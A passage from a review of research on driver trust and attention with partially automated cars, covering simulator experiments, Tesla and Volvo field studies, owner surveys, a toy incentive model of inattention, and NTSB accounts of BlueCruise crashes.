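Even 1,000 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. Suppose that every approach is alike and that the car fails on each with the same unknown probability p. The chance of 1,000 successes in a row is then (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003. If the car failed more often than that, a perfect record of this length would occur less than one time in twenty, so statisticians would say that the record rules out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence.

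Now suppose that the driver meets two such approaches every working day, or 520 a year. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one failure in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^520 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. The true rate may be far lower, and this is only the worst case that the record leaves open. But the driver can't tell from the record which it is. To bring the worst case down to a 1% chance of failure in a year, she would need about 155,000 approaches without a failure, which would take her 300 years.

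The Tesla driver was nearly right about the next stop considered on its own, since even in the worst case it would go well 99.7% of the time. But the driver shouldn't have relied on those odds when the car was visibly not slowing down. After 1,000 good stops it is reasonable to expect another, but what the driver can see through the windscreen is much better evidence about this particular stop than the record is.

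Real approaches also differ from one another, so a record of past ones is even weaker evidence of how the car will handle the next. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has met, because someone who has watched a car follow wide motorway curves many times is still inexperienced. A driver who has watched the car handle a thousand queues in daylight has learned little about how it will respond to a van that is half in the lane at dusk. The manual may mention such limits, but Walker and colleagues report that drivers who never encounter a limit on the road drop it from their idea of what the system can do.

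Supervising a car hides some of the evidence of how reliable it is. A careful driver who brakes as soon as she has doubts never finds out whether the car would have braked a moment later, and an inattentive driver doesn't see the near misses. Either can reach 1,000 uneventful stops without learning how often the car came close to failing.

Software updates can alter a vehicle's competence, as Feng notes, so they shorten the useful record further. If one arrived every month, the driver would have about 43 approaches with each version, and 43 successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 7%. This is too pessimistic if most of the software stays the same, but she can't know how much of her old record still applies. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but at only about half the rate probability theory prescribes. Drivers who did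 the same would be slow to notice that an update had made their car worse.

Manufacturers have far more data than any one driver. A company with 100,000 cars, each making two approaches a day, records more than 155,000 approaches in a single day. It can also separate them by weather, type of obstacle and software version. Drivers could calibrate their trust far better with these figures than with their own experience, if the company published them and counted the times a driver had to step in.

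### Whether calibration is the right goal

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't fit. Calibration compares trust with trustworthiness, which requires a fixed standard of correct performance and a known set of options. In the paper's example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. It answers correctly, but a storm breaks, and she slips and injures her head on a path with no shelter. Her trust in the answer was well placed, but the more important question was whether to go on at all.

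Benk and Sokol write about advice on decisions, and parts of driving suit calibration better than the hiker's problem does. Engineers can count how often a car crosses the lane markings, for example. Deciding whether to use the system on a foggy evening, with a tired driver and a child in the back, is more like the hiker's choice. They treat relying on an AI as one of several ways to cope with uncertainty, and adopting a rule as another. A driver who always switches the system off before roadworks doesn't need to know how well it recognises cones, and her rule remains safe after an update, though it may become needlessly cautious.

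A more far-reaching objection comes from a relational view of trust, which Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the John Lee who wrote with See) have tried to make measurable in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. On this view, designers should aim for a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation and the person respond to each other, rather than for maximum or calibrated trust. Researchers who study calibration usually take the machine's abilities as given and ask what information would bring the operator's trust into line with them. Chiou and Lee think this is insufficient in complex work, where people remain uncertain and have to make hard decisions whatever information the machine provides.

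They want the machine to have responsivity, which they define as the ability to anticipate what would be useful in varied situations and to provide it. They use five working criteria. The machine should have the resources for its task and report in good time when it doesn't. It should anticipate the person's needs and notice when she misses a signal. It should also make the division of tasks clear, interpret its surroundings, and put shared goals first when they conflict with one person's own. They knew of no instrument for measuring responsivity and were still developing one.

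To test whether the relational view replaces calibration, imagine two Level 2 cars that lose the lane equally often when the markings fade. One drifts without warning. The other slows down and tells the driver that it is losing the markings, does so earlier if she is looking at the screen, and keeps steering with her when she nudges the wheel. The second car is safer, especially for a driver who trusts it too much, but comparing how often the cars lose the lane would not show this. The relational view adds something here because it makes designers responsible for a problem that calibration tends to leave to the driver.

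But the owner of the responsive car will come to rely on its warnings. If it warns her of 95 of every 100 failures, she may start to wait for a warning, and the other five then become more dangerous than they would be in a car that never gave any. She needs calibrated trust in the warnings as well as in the steering. Chiou and Lee don't dispute that operators need the right information at the right time, so their view is better understood as adding to calibration than replacing it. It may go further in military or office work, where people and machines have time to settle conflicting goals. A Level 2 driver often has only a second or two, and as her car gets better at warning her of its limits, she has fewer chances to learn from experience which ones it doesn't warn her about.

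## How drivers' trust changes with information, experience and failure

Drivers learn what their cars can't do from what people tell them and from using the cars, and a single failure can teach them a lot. Failures on the road are rare and dangerous, so researchers usually stage them in driving simulators and ask people how much they trust the car before and after the failure.

### When the car fails or hands back control

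In a German experiment, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway and overtook other vehicles by itself. After each of seven overtaking manoeuvres, the researchers paused the simulation and gave them a short trust questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7. For about half of them, the car failed shortly before the fourth questionnaire. It sounded a warning, indicated, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

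| Average trust (1 to 7) | At the start | Before the failure | Just after it | One manoeuvre later | After the last manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without a failure | 4.88 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Group with a failure | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |

Trust fell by about 0.6 points after the failure and had recovered one manoeuvre later. After the last manoeuvre, the two groups did not differ significantly.

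This recovery is surprisingly complete. The car had failed in about one of seven manoeuvres, yet the people who saw it fail trusted it slightly more at the end than just before the failure. This may have been reasonable, because they now knew that a failure ended with the car parked safely at the roadside, so they could expect more failures and still worry less about them. Level 2 drivers don't have this reassurance, because their car may fail without warning.

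Both groups also received two requests to take over, which mark a limit of the system rather than a fault. Average trust fell from 5.5 to 5.3 after the first request and returned to 5.5 after the next manoeuvre. It fell again after the second request, near the end of the drive, and was still falling when the researchers last asked about it, so they couldn't tell whether it would have recovered.

In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a South Korean simulator experiment, 26 students tapped circles on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove. They took over four times: for a broken-down vehicle, for roadworks, at a motorway exit and for a pedestrian who stepped into the road. Their trust, again on a scale from 1 to 7, rose over the first three takeovers instead of falling. It dipped after the pedestrian, but the dip was small enough that it could be chance.

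The questionnaire may explain part of this. One of its nine statements was "I understand how the system will assist me". After a few takeovers, people know what the alarm sounds like and what to do next, so their score can rise even if they think no better of the car's driving. A takeover request also shows both that the car can't cope with the roadworks ahead and that it detected them in time. So a driver could sensibly trust the car less to drive through roadworks and more to warn her about them, but a single score can't show both changes.

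Participants who started with below-median trust gained 1.37 points by the third takeover, and the rest gained 0.69. The researchers interpret this as calibration, meaning that experience corrected the wary drivers' doubts. Some of the difference would probably have appeared anyway, because people who give unusually low answers once tend to give more average ones the next time. The researchers also didn't compare anyone's trust with what the simulated car could do, so they can't tell whether the wary drivers had been too wary. Walker and colleagues describe a clearer sign of good calibration, which is that drivers get ready to take over because they expect a request, but the Korean researchers timed only what people did after a request.

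### What drivers hear beforehand

In another experiment, with 47 people, the German researchers tested whether an explanation helps. Some participants heard before the drive that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also went through such a stop in practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

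When the car later failed, trust among uninformed drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering, while trust among informed drivers fell only from 5.75 to 5.67. The bad news in the explanation had not significantly lowered trust before the main drive, when the average was 5.19 with the explanation and 5.33 without it.

The explanation probably mattered more than experiencing a failure during practice. In the first experiment, everyone had experienced a failure during practice without learning its cause, and trust still fell when the car failed again. However, the two groups that experienced a failure in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 members. The researchers also tested each group's drop in trust separately instead of comparing the two drops, so the difference is less certain than the averages suggest.

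Steady trust is good only if it was justified to begin with. In this simulator, a driver who knew about white lorries could reasonably stay calm, because the car would stop by itself. In a Level 2 car, the same knowledge ought to make her trust the car less whenever a white lorry is near.

In *Trust rises, attention falls*, Chouchane and four colleagues (2026) tested ways of instructing drivers about Level 2 systems. They recruited 55 drivers who had never used such a system and put them in a simulator at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, with a complete car cabin on a moving platform. Each driver first heard a briefing of about five minutes. Twenty heard only that the car could drive by itself, that they had to watch the road, and that they had to take over if an alert sounded. Fifteen heard how the cameras work and why poor images make the system less accurate. The other 20 heard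 much the same facts as those 15, but with more emphasis on the conditions in which the system reaches its limits, such as rain and fog.

After a short practice drive, the car drove itself at about 80 km/h for 15 minutes. The vehicle ahead then braked harder than the automation could, an alert sounded, and the driver had to take over. At four points, drivers answered a single question about their trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

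| Briefing | Before it | After it | After practice | After the drive and takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| How the system works | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Where its limits lie | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Trust rose in every group, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. If anything, the drivers who had heard most about the system's limits gained the most trust, almost 20 points. Much of the increase came during the practice drive, on a straight stretch of motorway where nothing critical happened. Trust was about the same after the 15-minute drive as before it. That drive may still have raised trust at first, because the researchers asked the last question right after the emergency, which could have cancelled out the increase.

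This is only weak evidence that instruction is useless. The two fuller briefings overlapped a good deal, and the researchers did not check what participants had taken in. The briefings also described the system's limits in rain and fog, but participants met neither and instead had to deal with a car that braked hard. Chouchane and colleagues suspect that people who have heard a list of bad conditions may wait for those conditions instead of watching all the time. In the German experiment, by contrast, the explanation covered exactly the fault that participants later experienced.

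The briefings did make some difference to how quickly drivers took over. Drivers who had learned how the cameras work typically took over after 2.1 seconds, and those who had heard about the system's limits after 2.8. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in that extra time. The researchers had predicted the opposite result. They suggest that knowing how the system works helped drivers understand the dashboard displays, which this group also looked at for longer. But this group was the smallest, and its members were on average seven years younger than the drivers who had heard about limits. It was also not significantly faster than the group that received the minimal briefing.

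Drivers can also get information while the car is moving. Dikmen (2017), in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, showed people videos of driving in which graphics highlighted the vehicles that the car had detected. In some videos the system failed to highlight a vehicle. Viewers adjusted their trust better with the graphics, but Dikmen found no major safety benefit.

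### What Tesla owners report

Dikmen also worked with Catherine Burns on an online survey of Tesla owners in April and May 2016, about half a year after Tesla released Autopilot. Of the 121 respondents, 109 had used Autopilot. On a scale from 1 to 5, these users rated their trust at 4.02 on average and recalled an average of 2.83 from when they first used the system.

This increase came despite frequent mistakes. Among the Autopilot users, 62% had seen the car do something unexpected. About three quarters of the events they described were lane errors, in which the car swerved, tried to take an exit, or headed across the markings, sometimes towards oncoming traffic. Owners who had seen unexpected behaviour trusted Autopilot less than the others did. The mistakes may not have caused this difference, because these owners also remembered trusting it less from the start. Seeing the mistakes may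 have changed how they remembered their initial trust, or sceptical owners may have tested the car harder and noticed more of its mistakes.

None of these events had ended badly, and on average owners rated them a little below the middle of a five-point risk scale. Those who rated their event as riskier used Autopilot less often, but they didn't trust it noticeably less. An owner who takes the wheel in time may conclude that the car's mistakes are harmless, even though her own attention prevented the harm.

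Owners found the survey through online forums and social media. Of those who completed it, 94% were men and more than half called themselves computer experts. People who had tried Autopilot and stopped using it were less likely to take part. If they had begun with the same trust as everyone else and ended with the lowest possible rating, they would have to make up about 39% of all who had tried Autopilot to cancel the increase. That seems a lot, so trust probably did rise among early users, though perhaps by less than the survey suggests. The owners' memories are a bigger problem, because people who feel at ease with a system now may exaggerate how doubtful they once were.

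Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, interviewed 103 Autopilot users between February and June 2022. The interviews averaged more than an hour. Most of the users were found through online interest groups and personal contacts; 91% were men, and 30% were engineers. They had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months, and 82% also used FSD Beta, an early-access version of Full Self-Driving, which they had used for an average of eight months.

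Of these drivers, 93% trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it. Only 42% trusted FSD Beta, and 36% distrusted it. Before drivers first used FSD Beta, Tesla emailed them a warning that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time. Interviewees said the email made them more watchful, so a blunt warning may make drivers more alert than a neutral briefing would. But several also found FSD Beta hesitant or unpredictable, and they had much less experience with it than with Autopilot. The interviews can't show how much of the difference in trust came from the email.

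Some owners had learned very little when they collected the car. One started out with both hands off the wheel because nobody had explained how to use Autopilot. Another found the early drives frightening until learning that the gap to the car ahead was adjustable. The owners in Dikmen's survey rarely consulted their manuals to learn about a feature. When Autopilot arrived as a software update, 79% of its users read Tesla's release notes and 74% turned to online forums, so much of what they knew about its limits came from other enthusiasts.

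### When stated trust and behaviour come apart

How much people say they trust a car may not match how they drive it. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, asked 30 men aged 18 to 26 how much they trusted automation, then put them in a simulator where they had to brake for obstacles. The men drove by hand, supervised a semi-automated car, and rode in one that supposedly needed no help. In each automated condition, the car failed to deal with a real hazard in five of 20 trials.

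Participants spotted these hazards better in the car they knew they had to supervise. The instructions could explain this, but so could the cars' different displays or the fixed order of the conditions. Trust stated beforehand did not reliably predict how monitoring, hazard detection or reaction time changed between the two automated cars. With only 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Tang and colleagues did not ask about trust again after the drive. They treated behaviour as a sign of trust, so they can't show whether stated trust and behaviour diverge with experience.

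Tang and colleagues found that men who were readier to trust other people said they trusted automation less. Yet supervising the car, rather than driving by hand, slowed these men's braking more than it slowed the others'. The researchers call such drivers "wary but complacent" and suggest that they relied on the automation as they would on a teammate. The idea is interesting, but the evidence is thin because they correlated twelve measures with one another. About three of the 66 pairs would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if the measures were unrelated.

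In a study by Chouchane and colleagues, participants whose trust had grown more reported more mind-wandering during the drive. The correlation was 0.30, so one measure accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The paper's title claims that attention falls, which goes further than this evidence. The researchers asked about mind-wandering once and analysed eye movements in one 24-second stretch, so they did not observe attention falling over time. Drivers who looked back from the mirrors to the road more consistently reported less mind-wandering, but they didn't take over any faster.

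In the Korean experiment, people with more trust tapped more circles on the tablet, but takeovers didn't become measurably slower as trust grew. A slowdown of up to 0.47 seconds from the first takeover to the last is still consistent with the data, and a car at 100 km/h travels 13 metres in that time. Paying more attention to the tablet is a sensible use of trust at Level 3 but would be misuse at Level 2.

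Knowing the rules didn't prevent such misuse among the Tesla users. Of the people Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed, 79% knew that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and 90% knew that it is a hands-on system. One had written an entire email at the wheel, knowing that the car's camera wasn't monitoring the driver. Another felt safe enough to look away from the road for a couple of minutes.

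A driver quoted in the title of one article admits to overtrusting Autopilot. This admission makes more sense if trust is partly a habit of not checking, as Nguyen describes it, than if overtrust is only a mistaken belief about the car, which she could correct by thinking less of it. Another briefing would only repeat what a driver like her already knows.

### Whether experience makes trust more accurate

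Drivers' trust can become more accurate as it rises. For example, a beginner may wrongly expect the car to swerve at every lorry, then lose that expectation after an uneventful week. In the experiments that tracked trust over a drive, trust started around or above the middle of the scale and rose. This is as consistent with drivers losing excessive doubt as with their coming to trust the car too much.

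Some evidence suggests that experience helps drivers judge how far to trust a system. Dikmen cites a 2012 survey by Larsson in which drivers with adaptive cruise control became more aware of its limits the more they used it. The Tesla owners in the 2022 interviews trusted FSD Beta much less than Autopilot, so their trust in Autopilot did not extend to everything Tesla made. Drivers seem to learn a system's weaknesses from experience if those weaknesses appear often and are easy to see.

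Drivers get fewer of these lessons as the car improves. If a driver covers 15,000 kilometres a year, a car that needs correcting every 100 kilometres gives her 150 lessons a year, while one that needs correcting every 50,000 kilometres gives her less than one every three years. Dikmen similarly worries that frequent small mistakes may have kept owners in 2016 involved in the driving, and that later versions would make fewer of them. Updates can also introduce new mistakes. Some drivers interviewed in 2022 trusted the software more with each update, but another complained that something else broke whenever Tesla added a feature.

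The order of events may matter as much as the amount of experience. TUM's *trust in automated driving systems*, a short note by Technical University of Munich researchers on their own literature review, concludes that trust depends on the sequence and perceived quality of use, not just its duration. The German experiment fits this conclusion. A failure in the middle of the drive had no lasting effect on trust, while a takeover request near the end lowered trust for as long as the researchers measured it.

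Simulator studies and surveys of owners have nearly opposite weaknesses. In a simulator, researchers decide when the car fails and can ask about trust within minutes, but the drives are short, many participants are students, and nobody can get hurt. Drivers may be less forgiving of a failure that nearly makes them crash on a real road. Owners face real danger and have months or years of experience, but they have paid for the system, and those who lost faith in it or had a serious crash are probably missing from the surveys.

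Both groups report rising trust, which makes the increase fairly credible. To find out whether trust also becomes more accurate, researchers would have to follow ordinary buyers from their first day with the car. They would repeatedly ask each driver what they expect the car to manage on particular roads, and compare the answers with how often it needs correcting there.

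## What drivers do with their attention, and whether safeguards hold it

Several research groups have filmed drivers inside Level 2 cars on ordinary journeys. The footage shows where drivers look, what they have in their hands, and whether this changes over weeks of use, but it can't show what they expect of the car.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent each of 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the volunteers were to take both hands off the wheel, or to do something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone. It compares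 driving with Pilot Assist to manual driving, and the first two weeks to the last two.

Collecting the data took three years. The cars received two software updates in that time, so the researchers analysed three groups separately.

| Group | Drivers | Software | Distraction with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Original | Higher in the second fortnight than in the first |
| B | 10 | Improved lane centring | Higher in the second fortnight than in the first |
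| C | 9 | Improved lane centring and attention reminders | High throughout |

In all three groups, people ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that group C drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. Group C had the improved reminders, but the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on motorways, where the system works best. The new reminders clearly didn't make drivers attentive, but the trial can't show whether they helped a little or not at all.

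Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they do so mostly on quiet stretches, where they might have been distracted anyway, the comparison with manual driving exaggerates the effect of the automation. A smaller analysis makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten people in the same model of Volvo and also looked at adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. With cruise control alone, people were no more distracted than when they drove manually, and sometimes less. Drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road in order to steer, whereas Pilot Assist removes that reason to look by helping with the steering.

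IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, these ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures include a correction for errors in coding the video. With only ten drivers, the exact multiples mean little, and a seventeenfold increase can start from a very small number. The direction of the change is more credible because groups A and B show it too.

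### A harder job at first

AAA Foundation's field study *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) complicates this picture. Researchers trained 30 people with no experience of automation, each on one of five Level 2 cars. They then tested the drivers on two stretches of motorway, before and after six to eight weeks of commuting in the car. The test measured how quickly drivers responded to a signal while driving. Slower responses indicate that driving is taking up more of a person's attention.

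By this measure, drivers had a higher workload with the automation on than with it off. The researchers think the drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. They may also have been working out what the car was doing. That is part of supervision, but it leaves less attention for the traffic. Recordings of brain activity did not show the same pattern, so the result depends on one measure. After the weeks of commuting, the workload under automation had fallen, at least on the easier stretch. New users may therefore put more effort into supervising at first and then ease off.

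During the commutes, drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and the car had to warn them more and more often. They also did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but the increase was similar whether the automation was on or off, so some of what looks like growing reliance on automation may be people getting used to an unfamiliar car. The study was designed to control for differences in road, weather and traffic, so this finding deserves some weight against the Volvo trial. It can't explain why distraction in the Volvos rose with Pilot Assist but not with cruise control, though that contrast comes from only ten people.

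### Learning the rhythm of the reminders

IIHS and the AgeLab also gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied entirely on a torque sensor in the steering wheel to monitor the driver. If a driver ignored the first reminder and the alarms that followed, the car slowed to a stop and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

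The 14 drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half of these came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers may have learned from these false alarms that the reminder was about the wheel and had little to do with the road.

Only 72 warnings escalated beyond the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that in the seconds around each reminder, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, had both hands off the wheel and did other things. They answered the reminder faster, usually with a nudge of the wheel, and then took their hands off again sooner. A carmaker that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers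 were becoming more attentive.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, concluded that drivers had learned the sequence of warnings well enough to find gaps in it for other activities. They see this as partly encouraging, because people who learn a system's constraints so quickly could learn safer habits from better constraints. It is less clear whether the drivers were in more danger by the fourth week. The reminders shortened lapses of attention, and long lapses are riskier than short ones. But a driver who looks up only for a moment between many short lapses may not take in enough to notice a problem.

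### Vigilant at takeovers, looking away in between

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), reached a much more favourable conclusion about Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded to it in time. Rei summarised the results in *MIT Study*, on the technology site Slashdot, writing that drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases, responded promptly in 4.5%, and were never slow. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other".

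The researchers called this "functional vigilance". The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* quotes their definition, which covers noticing critical signals as well as choosing sensibly when to drive and when to supervise. This is useful because a driver who switches Autopilot off before all roadworks is supervising well, even if she relaxes on the open road.

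The sample is biased toward attentive drivers because it included only moments when Autopilot was switched off. A driver who never noticed that the car had drifted over a line, and was lucky enough to avoid a crash, wasn't counted.

The data also included no crashes. People in the study drove about 181,000 kilometres on Autopilot, whereas passenger cars in Sweden cover roughly 39 million kilometres for each crash that causes a severe or fatal injury. Even if Autopilot made such crashes many times more common, the study would probably not have recorded one.

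*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021), a later MIT study, analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on the motorway without any emergency. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off, and fewer of them were related to driving. ScienceAlert reports that most off-road glances during Autopilot use went to the large central screen. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances at the screen lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving. Researchers often treat two seconds as a limit because longer glances are associated with more crashes.

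Some of those looks may have helped with driving. In *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, 2026), Pnina Gershon points out that central screens now combine maps, music and pictures of the surrounding traffic, so it is hard to tell from a glance alone whether it was for driving. But drivers also checked their mirrors and side windows less, which is hard to explain as better supervision.

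Both sets of findings can be true. A driver may look at the screen for three seconds at a time on an empty road and still take over early at every junction she recognises as difficult. Her habit of looking at the screen becomes dangerous when the car makes a mistake somewhere that seemed easy, and a study of successful takeovers contains few such cases.

Another glance study, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, recorded 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic to test whether attention declines the longer Autopilot is on. Immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, they looked down and at the central screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The half-hour limit on attentive watching that Bainbridge described can't explain such an immediate change. These owners seem to have treated switching Autopilot on as permission to do something else.

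### What owners admit to

Drivers report much of this behaviour themselves. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 200 owners with General Motors' Super Cruise, 202 with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 with Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted. In addition, 53% of the Super Cruise users, 42% of the Autopilot users and 12% of the ProPILOT users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving.

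All three are Level 2 systems, so drivers have the same duty to supervise each one. The differences could come from the systems' design, their marketing or their buyers, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and ProPILOT stays on when the driver steers. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), an earlier account of the same survey, mentions Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. Most Super Cruise owners were men over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

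In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) counted how many people mentioned each kind of behaviour in the 103 interviews from 2022. Most drivers in those interviews said they trusted Autopilot, and far fewer trusted FSD Beta.

| What drivers described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Lower mental or physical workload | 73 | None |
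| Higher workload | None | 25 |
| Driving with one hand | 63 | 31 |
| Use on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 | None |
| Failing to monitor, eyes off the road | 46 | None |
| Driving with no hands | 21 | 2 |
| Mind wandering, or sleeping | 15 | None |

One driver went 44 miles on a motorway without looking up. Another was working on a laptop when the car entered a small town well above the speed limit, and a policeman stopped him. A third was talking to a passenger when the car ran over a block of styrofoam that neither he nor Autopilot had detected. Some people hung weights on the steering wheel so that the sensor would register a hand on it. Others said Autopilot made them more observant because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in the lane. Forty-seven people said something like this, including one who used the spare attention to count how many other drivers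 were on their phones.

These counts can't be read as rates because the interviews were open-ended. A person who didn't mention sleeping at the wheel may have done it, and one who mentioned it may have done it only once. Fewer people had FSD Beta, and they had used it for a much shorter time, but the contrast between the columns is still large. FSD Beta kept making mistakes. Drivers compared it to a student driver or a drunk toddler, and one driver had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip to work. People watched FSD Beta more closely than the other system, which seldom made mistakes.

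### Why a better car may get less attention

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this could be a reasonable response for each driver and still a bad result for everyone. Suppose that a failure nobody catches does 10,000 units of harm, that a driver who watches the road catches 90% of failures, and that watching takes 5 units of effort and boredom an hour, measured on the same scale. She watches only if it spares her more harm than the effort and boredom it takes.

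| The car fails once in | Expected loss per hour if nobody watches | Saved per hour by watching | Does she watch? | Expected loss per hour that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 10 | 9 | Yes | 1 |
| 2,000 hours | 5 | 4.5 | No | 5 |
| 10,000 hours | 1 | 0.9 | No | 1 |
| 100,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.09 | No | 0.1 |

With the first car, watching saves 9 units an hour for an effort of 5, so the driver watches, and she still loses 1 unit an hour to the failures she misses. The car that fails once in 10,000 hours is ten times as reliable, but watching it would save only 0.9 units an hour, which is less than the effort. She stops watching, so her expected loss is still 1 unit an hour, and the improvement only spares her the effort of watching.

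In the second row, the car is twice as reliable, so watching it is no longer worthwhile for the driver. She stops watching, and the expected loss rises from 1 unit an hour to 5. After that, the roads are safer than with the first car only if the new one fails less than once in 10,000 hours.

The driver gains from each improvement because she also saves the effort of watching. Her total loss, including that effort, falls from 6 units an hour to 5 and then to 1. Other road users don't benefit from the effort she saves. If half of the damage from a crash falls on them and she ignores it, watching even the worst of the four cars saves her only 4.5 units an hour. She then stops watching that car too, and the total loss to her and other road users is 10 units an hour.

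Real drivers don't know the failure rate and don't make this calculation. They may also watch less carefully instead of giving up altogether. The calculation is still useful because it treats inattention as a response to incentives, which fits several of the findings better than fatigue or ignorance does. It explains why Tesla owners looked away as soon as Autopilot was on, and why FSD Beta, with all its faults, kept people alert.

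It also suggests that, to keep a driver watching a car that fails once in 10,000 hours, a safeguard has to make inattention at least 4.1 units an hour worse for her than it is now. Reminders and lockouts can do that, but only if paying attention is the easiest way to avoid them. If she can also avoid them by occasionally tugging the wheel, at a burden of half a unit an hour, she will do that instead of paying attention.

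### Seeing the hazard and waiting for the car

The calculation assumes that a driver who watches will usually act. An experiment on a Swedish test track casts doubt on this. The participants were 106 Volvo Cars employees who didn't work on automation. Each sat in a car that steered itself almost perfectly while following another vehicle at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver had about three seconds to avoid it.

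The first 30 people got brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders, and the car braked for an obstacle on its own. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, one for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They were warned if they looked away too much, and the warnings worked well, with drivers' eyes on the road 93% of the time shortly before the obstacle appeared. Yet 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle, even though most of the group had been told in a class that the car wouldn't detect objects on the road. Half of those who took the class also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 drivers crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who got no reminders. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel when they crashed.

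Many of the drivers who hadn't acted said they had expected the car to do something and realised too late that it wouldn't. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. The researchers concluded that a driver has to look at the threat and also understand that she must act.

That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment doesn't separate looking from understanding as cleanly as they suggest. Among the 16 people who crashed after the training, 38% had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle, so some who crashed may have lost time by looking elsewhere. The trust ratings were collected after the crash, when having trusted the car was a convenient explanation for it. Nobody was in real danger either, since a safety driver was on board, and some participants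 remarked that hitting the target would have been harmless.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 nevertheless followed much the same course. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, describes them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both San Antonio and Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at over 70 mph at night with BlueCruise on. Moments before each crash, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around vehicles that had stopped in the lane. The Ford drove into them, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Three people died in the two crashes. More than a mistaken expectation affected these drivers' attention, however. The San Antonio driver was occupied with the car's central screen, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably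 using a phone.

### Cameras

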